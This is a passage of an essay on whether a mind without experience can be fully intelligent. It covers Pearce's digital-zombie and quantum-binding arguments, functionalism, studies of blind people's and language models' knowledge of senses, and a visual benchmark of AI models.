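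The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis gave a different reply. They hold that Mary gains new abilities but learns no new fact, according to *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, which criticises their view. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. Her discovery is like learning to swim, which nobody can do just by reading even a complete book about it.

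One objection is that people can know what something is like without having these abilities. Someone looking at a shade of green paint knows exactly what it looks like, but an hour later may be unable to picture it or pick it out from similar shades. Lewis and Nemirow could answer that the person has the abilities while looking and then loses them.

If Lewis and Nemirow are right, a mind without experience lacks no facts about the world, but it may lack abilities, which affect performance more directly than facts do. Some of the abilities Mary gains when she leaves the room have good substitutes. For example, she could already have identified ripe tomatoes with an instrument that measures wavelengths. Picturing red has no such substitute, but it is hard to think of a task that requires it and whose result another person could check.

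### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, applies these ideas to machines in *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020). He starts from the premise that a general intelligence cannot be narrower than a human one. Some people spend much of their lives exploring unusual states of consciousness and how these depend on the brain, so he argues that a "full-spectrum superintelligence" would have to master the subjective properties of mind as well as the formal ones. His slogan for this is "Turing plus Shulgin". Alexander Shulgin was a chemist who designed psychedelic drugs and described what they were like to take.

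Pearce calls a machine without experience a zombie, and writes that "sentience is literally inconceivable to a digital zombie". People who try a new drug can reason about its effects afterwards because they have felt them. A zombie could apply logic to other people's descriptions, but Pearce thinks no algorithm could derive an understanding of experience from them, and that the zombie could not even know it was a zombie. He compares calling it generally intelligent to describing someone who could never grasp basic arithmetic as intelligent.

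Whether this argument applies to computers depends on whether they can have experiences. Pearce thinks digital computers cannot, because of the binding problem, which is the problem of explaining how many separate processes produce a single experience. For example, when a person watches a football match, different brain cells respond to the colour, edges and movement of each shirt, yet the person sees whole players, and can see all 22 at once.

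Pearce thinks binding, the combining of information into a unified experience, is extremely useful. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, which would be dangerous if they faced several hungry lions. But the brain damage that causes this disorder also disrupts how the brain combines information. The disorder therefore shows that combining information is useful, but it doesn't show that a machine needs a unified experience to do it.

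According to Pearce, a digital computer could not bind experiences even if each of its bits had a tiny experience of its own, just as the people of China would not become a single conscious being if they all held hands. In *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, an interview with Pearce, Vinding (2021) sums up the argument in four steps. Pearce accepts all four, but some are much better supported than others.

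| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Human experience is unified. | It seems so to most people. |
| The mind is entirely physical. | Most scientists assume this. |
| A unified mind must therefore be a unified physical state. | Philosophers dispute this. |
| Only quantum-coherent states are unified in the right way. | This is Pearce's conjecture. |

Even the unity of experience is less certain than it seems. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) warns that people can report only the experiences they notice and remember. They might immediately forget experiences that are separate from the rest, or join them to the rest by looking for them. He compares relying on such reports to visiting a masonic lodge and concluding that everyone is a freemason.

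The step from a unified mind to a unified physical state is also doubtful. A newspaper photograph consists of thousands of separate dots but shows a single scene, and the brain might likewise represent a single scene with many separate cells. Pearce could answer that the dots make a picture only for someone who looks at them, and that nobody is inside the brain to look at the cells. Anyone who thinks separate cells are enough would then have to explain how using the cells' information together could amount to having one experience.

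### The quantum conjecture and its test

Pearce uses quantum mechanics to answer the binding problem. A quantum object can be in a superposition, which is a single state that combines several others. Pearce suggests that the brain cells responding to a shirt's colour, edges and movement are briefly in one superposition, and that this superposition is the experience of seeing the shirt. The bits of a digital computer have to stay separate for its programs to work, so on this view the computer could never have a unified experience.

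Pearce's second conjecture is that experience is what physical things are made of. Physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is in itself, and he thinks people's own experience shows them a small part of what it is. He needs this conjecture because a superposition of brain cells would not explain experience if being in one felt like nothing.

The main objection is that a brain is too warm and wet for superpositions to last long. Heat and collisions disrupt them, and Pearce accepts the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that they last about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) or less in the brain. A thought that takes a tenth of a second is a hundred trillion times as long. Pearce replies that a mind could be a rapid series of these states, as a film is a series of still pictures. He suggests that a kind of natural selection among quantum states gives the series its order, but he hasn't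 worked out how. According to BLTC Research, which publishes Pearce's work, Tegmark also denies that there is a binding problem to solve.

Pearce's conjecture, unlike many ideas about consciousness, makes a prediction that an experiment could refute. His *Non-Materialist Physicalism* proposes growing a network of neurons in a dish and training it to recognise objects. Researchers would record which neurons fire together for each object, then look for interference, the sign of a superposition, at timescales below a femtosecond. The conjecture predicts interference that involves exactly the neurons that fire together. It would fail if researchers found no interference, or only noise unrelated to what the network was recognising.

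Pearce says that this is beyond present technology, and recent experiments show how far beyond it is. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that sent clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms through three gratings of laser light. The clusters produced a striped pattern. Particles obeying classical physics could also have produced stripes, so the researchers varied the power of the middle laser, and the stripes' contrast changed as quantum theory predicts. Scientific American's *Largest-ever ‘superposition’ supersizes Schrödinger’s cat* reports that each cluster was in a superposition of locations 133 nanometres apart. According to the University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity*, the experiment has since 2026 held the record for the heaviest particle to show such interference.

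The clusters were about 8 nanometres wide. The body of a neuron is often about 10,000 nanometres wide, so its volume is greater by a factor of roughly

$$\left(\frac{10{,}000}{8}\right)^3 \approx 2 \text{ billion}.$$

Pedalino and colleagues think a taller apparatus might work with particles a hundred times heavier, but that would still leave a factor of about 20 million. The clusters also flew through a vacuum, while Pearce's test needs living neurons that are warm enough to work.

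There is no other good evidence for the conjecture so far. *Testing quantum markers of brain processes* (Ghose and Pinotsis, 2025), which studies whether quantum equations can describe neurons, states that there is no evidence of fundamental quantum effects at the neural level. Pearce himself, in his slides for a conference in Berkeley (*Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, 2026), tells his audience to believe what he says about digital zombies only if and when experiments vindicate him, which has not happened yet.

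### Knowing less and performing worse

If Pearce is right that no digital computer will ever have experiences, such computers would lack phenomenal knowledge, but they might still do everything at least as well as people. In Pearce's own example, someone with a record of a chess game played by Garry Kasparov can repeat every move without knowing what the pieces felt like. Pearce uses this to illustrate how much of the mind a copy of its behaviour would leave out, but it also shows that the copy would play just as well.

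In his more recent work, Pearce seems to accept that machines without experience could outperform people at many tasks. *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence* defines artificial superintelligence as software that radically surpasses all humans in most or all intellectual tasks. It lists a "zombie" version of this software as one ingredient of full-spectrum superintelligence, along with brain chips and genetically altered people. Pearce therefore allows for superintelligence in nearly Bostrom's sense but denies that it would be the most complete kind of mind.

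Pearce thinks that conscious minds can do some things no digital computer can. The clearest case is exploring new states of consciousness. Suppose a chemist makes a drug that causes a feeling nobody has ever had. A volunteer can take it and find out what the feeling is like. A machine without experience could predict the drug's effects on the brain and analyse the volunteer's report, but it could not find out by having the feeling itself. If the task is to find out what the feeling is like, the machine fails but the volunteer succeeds, so this is a relative limit.

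Judging what matters is a more important case. Pearce argues that pleasure and pain show people what is good and bad, and that a zombie could never understand why anything matters. In familiar situations, a machine could learn to match people's judgements without this understanding. It might have more trouble with something unfamiliar, such as a network of living neurons grown in a laboratory. Pearce thinks some of these networks could suffer, but they could not cry out or complain. A machine that knew suffering only by its usual signs would have little evidence to judge by. People would also have to guess, but they would know from experience what suffering is.

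Pearce also doubts that a zombie could explain consciousness. A scientist who had never experienced anything might not see what needed explaining, and might accept a theory that left it out. But a good theory of consciousness should make predictions about brains and what people say, and a machine could test those as well as anyone.

Pearce's claims about perception are easier to check, and they look weaker. He argues that binding may explain why a bumblebee copes with unpredictable surroundings much better than a robot. Bees may still fly better than any robot of their size, but driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic while tracking many cars, bicycles and pedestrians at once. Pearce calls the methods that computers use in place of binding "workarounds", but they are good enough to get a passenger home safely.

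### Whether a model of experience is enough

Most tasks that involve people's feelings require a machine to predict what people will do and say. Critics of the argument from experience say the machine needs only a model of how experiences affect behaviour, not the experiences themselves.

Suppose an injury causes severe pain in 80 percent of patients and mild pain in the rest. Of those in severe pain, 90 percent ask for more painkillers, compared with 10 percent of those in mild pain. The share of all patients who ask is

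$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

A machine that had never felt pain could get the same figure by counting requests in hospital records. To make better predictions about individual patients, it could estimate each one's pain from heart rate, facial expression and what the patient said, and use that estimate in its calculations.

People often predict how a friend will react to bad news by imagining hearing it themselves. This is quick and needs little data, but it goes wrong when the friend is very different from them. A machine without experience could not do this, so it might need many more examples to predict equally well. Existing models have plenty of examples. Whether or not Claude 3.5 Sonnet feels anything, it outperformed the human persuaders in Schoenegger's quiz experiment.

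Pearce's critics can use one of his arguments against him. He says, plausibly, that experiences must have effects, because otherwise people would never talk about them. If an experience changes what people say or do, an observer can in principle detect the change and include it in a model. If it has no such effect, lacking it cannot lower a machine's score on any task that people can mark.

A model still has to be based on evidence, and sometimes there isn't any. Before anyone has taken the chemist's new drug, a person who has tried similar drugs might guess its effects better than a machine that has only read about those drugs. How much a mind can learn about experiences it has never had is partly a factual question, which researchers have studied by testing blind people and language models.

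If brains were quantum computers, as Pearce conjectures, a digital computer might take far too long to simulate one accurately. But nobody has shown that brains solve any problem this way, and a machine could often get the same result without simulating a brain. Any remaining limit would apply to digital computers but perhaps not to quantum ones. Pearce accepts that quantum computers might one day have experiences, though he doubts they would feel pleasure or pain.

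### Whether the right organisation would bring experience with it

Functionalists reject the assumption that a digital computer would have no experiences. They define a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injuries cause and that makes a creature protect itself, complain and avoid the same danger in future, so a computer that had a state with these causes and effects would feel pain too.

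The usual argument for this is that very different bodies seem able to support the same kind of experience. Octopuses probably feel pain, although their nervous systems are unlike ours. Schwitzgebel adds the example of friendly aliens who land on Earth, discuss philosophy and cry out when they are hurt. Most people would suppose they feel pain, even if their thinking turned out to depend on fluid in tubes rather than neurons.

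If functionalism is true, digital computers could in principle have experiences, and a machine built to do everything that people do might have them as a result. It would not automatically have every human experience, because it could do the same tasks with a very different internal organisation.

Pearce objects that functionalists contradict themselves when they say a program both is a conscious state and generates one, since nothing can cause itself. This is a fair criticism of some careless wording, but a functionalist can avoid it by saying only that being in pain is the same thing as being in a state with the right causes and effects.

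Critics have a better objection, that describing a process is not the same as carrying it out. A computer model of a hurricane produces no rain. Functionalists can answer that thinking is unlike rain, because a computer that models a calculation also performs it. The two sides disagree about whether feeling is more like calculation or more like rain.

Some functionalists imagine surgeons replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. She still behaves normally and says she feels fine, which suggests to them that a silicon brain can be conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that the chips would make her say she was conscious whether or not she was. He adds that real neurons respond to so many chemicals, small timing differences and slow internal changes that perhaps only another neuron could do exactly the same job.

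Schwitzgebel is equally unconvinced by arguments that machines cannot be conscious. Some theorists hold that only living things can be conscious, because they constantly maintain and rebuild themselves. He replies that nobody has properly explained why consciousness should require this, and that a robot could order spare parts and repair its shell. He lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, including unity, and argues that nobody knows which of them are. If unity is not essential, a computer might be conscious without solving Pearce's binding problem.

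Schwitzgebel concludes that nobody knows whether AI systems will soon be conscious, and that before anyone finds out, people will build thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed. Experts disagree. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent expected it by 2100. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks conscious AI is very far off, if it is possible at all.

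According to Schwitzgebel, most experts think that existing language models are not conscious, though the models already do better than most people at tasks such as explaining the ironies of *Hamlet*. Either a machine can do a lot of intellectual work without experience, or these experts are wrong and digital computers can have experiences. In both cases, a lack of experience has not kept computers from doing this work.

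### Experiences that people lack

If full intelligence requires having had every kind of experience, then no human has ever been fully intelligent either. Hume accepted that other creatures might have senses that humans cannot conceive of, and Nagel thought that he could not know what life is like for someone born deaf and blind.

Bat sonar, the standard example of an experience closed to people, is not completely closed to them. Nagel mentions in a footnote that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and that knowing what this is like might help someone imagine roughly what a bat experiences. Sighted people can learn to do it too. One of them told WWNO (2013), a radio station, that it was like being outdoors on a starry night with no moon. He had a vague sense of the space around him and then suddenly noticed a wall looming nearby. A bat can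 do far more with echoes, and its experience is presumably very different.

Pearce agrees that people are ignorant of most possible experiences, and he expects our descendants to explore billions of kinds of experience that nobody has had yet. But he thinks lacking some experiences differs importantly from lacking all of them. A person who has never used sonar still knows what it is to perceive something and can use sight and hearing as a starting point, while a zombie would have no experience to start from.

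That difference may be real, but knowing what sight is like has not helped people much to understand sonar. Engineers used the physics of sound to build sonar that maps the ocean floor. Biologists learned how bats hunt by recording their cries and playing artificial echoes to them. A machine without experience could study people in much the same way, with the advantage that people can answer questions.

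## What people and machines know about things they have never experienced

Research suggests that blind people know a fair amount about how things look, and that language models trained only on text know a fair amount about the senses, so missing experience doesn't seem to leave a large gap in knowledge. The gaps researchers did find are still informative, as are the mistakes that current AI models make with pictures.

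### What blind people know about animals

John Locke thought a blind man could learn to call marigolds yellow but might suppose that yellow was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much blind people know about appearance by comparing 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. For some tasks, they also used 35 sighted people online as a reference group.

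In the main task, participants sorted cards bearing the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. Nobody saw any pictures. The table shows how closely participants' piles matched, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group |
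|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind and sighted people agreed most about the shape of animals and least about their colour. If blind people had learned about animals by remembering what sighted people told them, they should have done better on colour than on shape, because colour is easier to put into words. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two, such as "white", but gave long and vague descriptions of their shape piles.

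Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. This method doesn't work for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 30 percent thought the same of elephants. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. The method was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted participants said skin.

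Locke would have explained the poor results on colour differently. A blind person has felt round things and can connect the word "round" with that experience, but has nothing to connect with the word "white". Kim and colleagues accept that their data can't rule this out. A third possibility is that blind people hear too little about animal colours. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied to Kim and colleagues in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, the gap comes partly from a lack of information, and a mind with better sources might not have it.

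Animals may also be an unusually hard test. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* compared how blind and sighted people gestured about and described animals, tools and other objects, and the two groups differed most on animals. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* similarly reports that they differ more on birds and mammals than on places. It adds that sighted people in industrial societies tend to judge animals by their looks, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat. So some of the disagreement may arise because most city dwellers know little about animals beyond their appearance.

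### How people work out colours they cannot see

Blind people understand more about colour than their sorting of animals suggests. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), a later study by Kim, Bedny and others found that people blind from birth know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why, and can make sensible predictions about invented objects. Barratt, writing about the same study for the British Psychological Society, reports that blind people's inferences from an object's category closely resembled those of sighted people.

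In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked how people reach such conclusions. They had 19 blind and 59 sighted adults guess how many colours manufactured objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers, and in each pair bright colours would help one object do its job but not the other.

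Blind people's guesses had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. But blind and sighted people gave different reasons. One sighted person said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person said that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. The blind participant was using a theory about why people make things colourful, which would also apply to a toy nobody had described to her.

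Blind people even share some colour associations that seem to come from the senses. Sighted people tend to say that red is heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age say so too, though less strongly.

Brain scans suggest that sighted people have two stores of knowledge about colour, one from seeing and one from language and reasoning, while people blind from birth or early childhood have only the second. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020) reports that some brain regions supported knowledge of objects' colours only in sighted people, but a region towards the front of the left temporal lobe did so in both groups. *Early language exposure affects neural mechanisms of semantic representations* describes the contents of the two stores as highly similar,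 which would explain how blind people can give much the same answers about colour as sighted people.

Losing a sense can also free parts of the brain for other work. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* mentions evidence that blind people may understand grammatically difficult sentences better than sighted people. This may be because the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language in people blind from birth.

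### Seeing a shape for the first time

In 1688 the Irish lawyer William Molyneux asked Locke whether a blind man who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch could tell which was which just by looking if he suddenly gained his sight. The question tests whether experience through one sense can substitute for experience through another.

Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011), in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, tested children who had been blind from birth with conditions that surgery could treat. Soon after surgery, each child felt a shape without seeing it and then tried to pick it out by sight. Only five children took part, aged 8 to 17, according to *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration*. The researchers used 20 pairs of simple solid shapes from a children's toy set and made sure they looked large, so that blurred vision would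 not matter much.

The children could match one seen shape to another, but they did little or no better than chance at matching a seen shape to a felt one. Years of handling objects had not taught them what those objects would look like. Within days they improved greatly, to about 80 percent according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*. The article quotes the neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone, who thinks the change was too quick for much rewiring of the brain.

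Critics doubt that the first result answers Molyneux's question, because the children might not yet have seen the objects as solid shapes. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* reports the philosopher John Schwenkler's objection that a child could match two seen objects by something as simple as the number of lines, without seeing either as a cube. *Multimodal theories of recognition and their relation to Molyneux's question* adds that newly sighted people may be poor at judging depth, and supports a proposal to repeat the test with raised line drawings, which can be recognized without judging depth.

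Molyneux's question is also narrower than asking what a mind could find out. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* sets out the standard reading, on which the newly sighted person has to recognise the shape at once, without reasoning her way to the answer. A superintelligence would not have to follow that rule. If it knew how light travels and that a cube has corners and a sphere has none, it could calculate what each would look like to a camera before anyone switched the camera on.

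### What language models learned about the senses from text

Blind people can use touch, hearing, smell and taste to understand sight by analogy. A language model trained only on text has no senses, so it is a more extreme test of what can be known without experience.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models text descriptions of pairs of colours, tones, flavours and other stimuli, and asked them to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three examples of ratings by people. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with the judgements of people who had seen, heard or tasted the actual stimuli.

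The best model's correlation with people was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.89 for colour. It was lower for spoken consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and the sounds of musical instruments (0.42). But when the researchers split their human listeners into two groups, the groups had a correlation of only 0.46 with each other on consonants, so the model did as well there as anyone could expect.

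The answers also reproduced known patterns in human perception. People hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, and the models rated them that way too. When the researchers plotted GPT-4's colour ratings so that similar colours were close together, the familiar colour wheel appeared.

The high score for colour may be less impressive than it looks, because the models received each colour as a code that gives its amounts of red, green and blue light. Simple arithmetic on the codes is already informative. On a scale from 0 to 255, a typical orange is (255, 165, 0), a purple is (160, 32, 240) and pure green is (0, 255, 0). Their distances from pure red, (255, 0, 0), are

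$$\sqrt{165^2} = 165, \qquad \sqrt{95^2 + 32^2 + 240^2} \approx 260, \qquad \sqrt{255^2 + 255^2} \approx 361.$$

This puts orange closest to red and green furthest away, as people do. Nobody knows whether the models did anything like this calculation. But they scored highest on pitch, loudness and colour, the three cases where numbers can describe the stimulus precisely.

Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). When Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes for 330 colours and asked for their names in Russian, it also divided the blues into a dark group and a light group, though it drew the boundary in a different place from Russian speakers. The codes were the same in both languages, so arithmetic can't explain why the model split the blues in Russian. It must have learned the difference from how people use the words. It also made some mistakes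 in English, where "turquoise" was its main choice for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for people.

Hauptman and colleagues also included a text-only version of GPT-4 in their colour study. It guessed how many colours objects have, and its guesses had a correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. The researchers also compared the guesses within each pair of objects, such as how many more colours a fairy-tale book has than an instruction manual. On this measure, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with blind people (0.6) but not reliably with sighted people (0.23).

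### Where the models' knowledge was weaker

Xu, Peng and colleagues tested a much wider range of concepts in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), a later version of which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 English words on 18 scales, following the same instructions as people who had already rated them. Some scales have little to do with the body, such as whether a word stands for something good or bad. Others measure how much people experience a thing through each of the senses, or through actions with particular parts of the body.

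Both models' ratings matched people's more closely on the less bodily scales. GPT-4's median correlation with human ratings was 0.77 on those scales, compared with 0.57 on the sensory and motor scales. GPT-3.5's median correlations were 0.64 and 0.35. Both models had correlations above 0.9 for how good or bad a thing is, but GPT-4's was only 0.58 for how much a thing involves the feet and legs.

These results support the view that text is a poor source of knowledge about the body. But people also disagree with one another about such ratings. When Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual people, its ratings agreed with theirs about as closely as people's ratings agreed with each other on sight, touch, taste, internal sensations, and actions of the hands and arms. The agreement was weaker for hearing, smell, and actions of other parts of the body.

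Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to sight. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.27 to 0.76 on the visual scale, and from 0.26 to 0.91 on the scale for how easily people can picture a thing. The correlation for touch rose too, and Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that learning from one sense can help with others.

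Marjieh and colleagues compared the same two models and reached a different conclusion. In their tests, GPT-4 improved on the older models by about as much for pitch and taste as for colour, so they attributed the improvement to better training on text. The two studies measured different things, and neither could isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways OpenAI had not disclosed. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, only one of them on images.

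More recent models still differ from people. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models' ratings were closer to human ones, but that GPT-4o rated hearing, touch and internal sensations as more important than people did. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on a task that psychologists had given people, which was to list the properties of abstract concepts. People's answers often drew on sensations, feelings and other bodily experience, and the study found a large and consistent gap between the models and people.

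The researchers also looked inside two of Google's Gemma 3 models and found features related to the senses, internal states and social life. So these models may have some of the relevant knowledge without drawing on it as people do. This difference isn't necessarily a defect, since someone who defines "justice" without mentioning a feeling in the stomach may still understand it well.

### An exam that is easy for people

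Ratings of words are a poor measure of how well a machine can use its senses. *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google benchmark of questions that people find easy, tests this more directly. Many of its questions come with a picture. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

The benchmark contains 136 families of questions, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill but might change the names or the layout. The researchers gave every original question to four people, who had only pen and paper, and kept it only if at least three answered correctly. On the remaining questions, people were right 91 percent of the time and usually needed about a minute.

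Eighteen models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, which is better than the people were. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each. If it answered question $j$ correctly $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

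This standard is strict, because a model that gets just one of its 24 answers in a family wrong scores only 5/15, or one third, for that family. The five best models averaged 86 percent by this measure, and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent.

The exam's researchers used an AI model to sort the wrong answers by cause. It classed 73 percent as errors of visual perception, and a second model classed 72 percent that way. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models tested did best on mathematics and worst on pictures.

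More reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. Raising Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its family score from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision.

The exam includes only questions that at least one older model got wrong, so the scores do not show how often models fail at ordinary tasks. People did not answer the variants or take repeated tests, so nobody knows how they would score on the severe measure. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

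### Lack of experience or weak eyesight

These results might encourage a defender of the argument from experience. The models were trained on more text than any person could read, and they fail mainly at visual perception. More reasoning does not help them, just as it would not help Jackson's Mary learn what red looks like.

But a simpler reason why reasoning doesn't help is that a model that has missed one of the mugs will get the wrong total however carefully it counts the others. *Do You See Me* (2025), a benchmark that tries to separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning, gives an example in which a model had to count the dots in certain boxes. It reasoned correctly but misread the number of dots in some of them. A short-sighted person without glasses could make the same mistake despite having visual experience.

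The pattern of errors in *Humanity's First Exam* also points to weak processing. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family of four questions, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. A model that lacked something essential for understanding that type of picture should fail the whole family. Many wrong answers were off by one, and some errors involved partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring.

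Visual scores can also change quickly between versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a family score of 31 percent on vision, and Fable 5.2 scored 62 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90 percent. Fable's improvement is much more likely to come from extracting more information from an image than from having more experience. If a lack of experience had caused the earlier failures, Anthropic would have had to give the model much more of it between versions.

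Experience may still matter to vision. Perhaps people count mugs so easily because they see consciously, and models are slowly developing a substitute for conscious sight. Even then, the substitute is improving, and the best models already make few mistakes.

### What the tests cannot measure

All these studies measure what people and models can say or do. They can show whether someone knows that bananas are yellow, or that orange is more like red than green is, but not whether anyone knows what yellow looks like. A woman blind from birth could sort the animals by colour exactly as sighted people do if she had memorised enough facts.

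Knowledge of how colours are related has the same limitation. Suppose one man's experience of colour were reversed, so that ripe tomatoes gave him the experience other people get from grass. He would still call tomatoes red and rate orange as similar to red. His answers could correlate perfectly with other people's, and no test of similarity would reveal the difference.

A machine's own statements are no better as evidence. When Hauptman and colleagues asked the text-only GPT-4 why it had given its answer about instruction manuals, its explanation began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen a manual. The model had learned how people explain such answers, and people have usually seen the things they are talking about.

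The studies are more useful for judging whether minds need experience to form concepts or build working models. Blind adults reason well about colour, so a person can have the concept of a colour without seeing it. Text-trained models have never heard a note, but they predict how similar two notes will sound to people. In these cases, people and models could often rely on second-hand knowledge instead of experience.

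However, all of this knowledge was second-hand. The blind participants grew up among sighted people, and the models learned from text by people with working senses. If nobody had ever seen colours, neither would have had colour words to learn. The experiments therefore don't show how much a mind could learn about something that no one has experienced.

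## Whether a mind can master what it cannot conceive

Blind people and language models learned about colour from people who could see it. Nobody can teach a machine about something that no person has ever experienced or thought of, so a machine that learned from human writing might seem bound to fail at any task involving such a thing. That conclusion requires a step from what a mind can represent to what it can do:

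1. A mind can succeed at a task that involves something only if it can represent that thing.
2. A mind cannot add to the things it can represent.
3. A machine that learns from human writing starts with only the concepts people already have.
4. So it cannot succeed at any task that involves something people have no concept of.

McGinn and Wolpert can hold that some truths lie beyond human concepts without taking this step, but anyone who uses their ideas to argue that superintelligence is limited has to take it. The first two premises are false as stated, though each has a weaker version that is harder to dismiss. Machines that have found things people missed provide a more direct test of the conclusion.

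### Success without understanding

Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. They had no concept of a microbe, but they could see which dough rose, and they saved some of it to start the next batch. So a mind can succeed at a task that involves microbes without being able to represent them.

Natural selection has no concepts, yet it produced eyes. A patch of light-sensitive skin lets an animal tell day from night. If the patch lies in a hollow, the animal can also tell roughly where the light comes from. A deeper hollow with a narrow opening forms a crude image, and a clear lump of tissue in the opening sharpens it. Each change helped the animals that had it survive, so eyes improved even though nothing in the process represented light or lenses.

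A mind can use the same method as natural selection. In 2006 NASA launched satellites with antennas designed by a program that had varied the shapes at random and kept the ones that worked best.

This method needs some sign of partial success. Suppose a lock has 100 switches and opens only when all of them are in the right position. Someone who tried every setting would face

$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

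possibilities. If the lock clicked whenever a switch moved into its right position, the same person could open it by flipping each switch once and flipping it back if there was no click. Eyes are like the clicking lock, because even a slightly better eye is useful.

People can also work with things that nobody can picture, such as a four-dimensional cube. It has 16 corners, and if its edges are one metre long, its longest diagonal is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$ metres. This example refutes a stricter version of the first premise, that a mind has to picture a thing in order to reason about it. It does not refute the first premise itself, because the symbols are a way of representing the cube.

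### Problems that a mind cannot pose

A defender of the first premise can reply that a mind cannot try to solve a problem it cannot pose. The bakers knew that they wanted bread to rise, but nobody in 1700 could have tried to make a quantum computer more reliable, or even noticed that they were failing to.

However, people can state most of their goals in familiar terms, even when the solutions involve unfamiliar things. Someone in 1700 could have wished for a way to send a message across the Atlantic in a few minutes. A machine limited to the problems people can pose might still solve them far better than people do.

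The reply is stronger when applied to the steps toward a goal. To lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, engineers had to solve problems of electrical resistance and insulation that nobody in 1700 could have stated. Breeding faster pigeons and building faster ships would never have led to the cable. The first premise is therefore plausible for tasks that, like the silent lock, offer no gradual route to success. These may include many of the tasks people most want a superintelligence to do.

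A mind can sometimes notice that it is missing a concept. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He could describe the problem in the language of his time, but solving it required the idea of curved spacetime, which Albert Einstein used to explain the shift in 1915. The ability of other minds to do the same depends on whether they can acquire new concepts.

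### Instruments, notation and new senses

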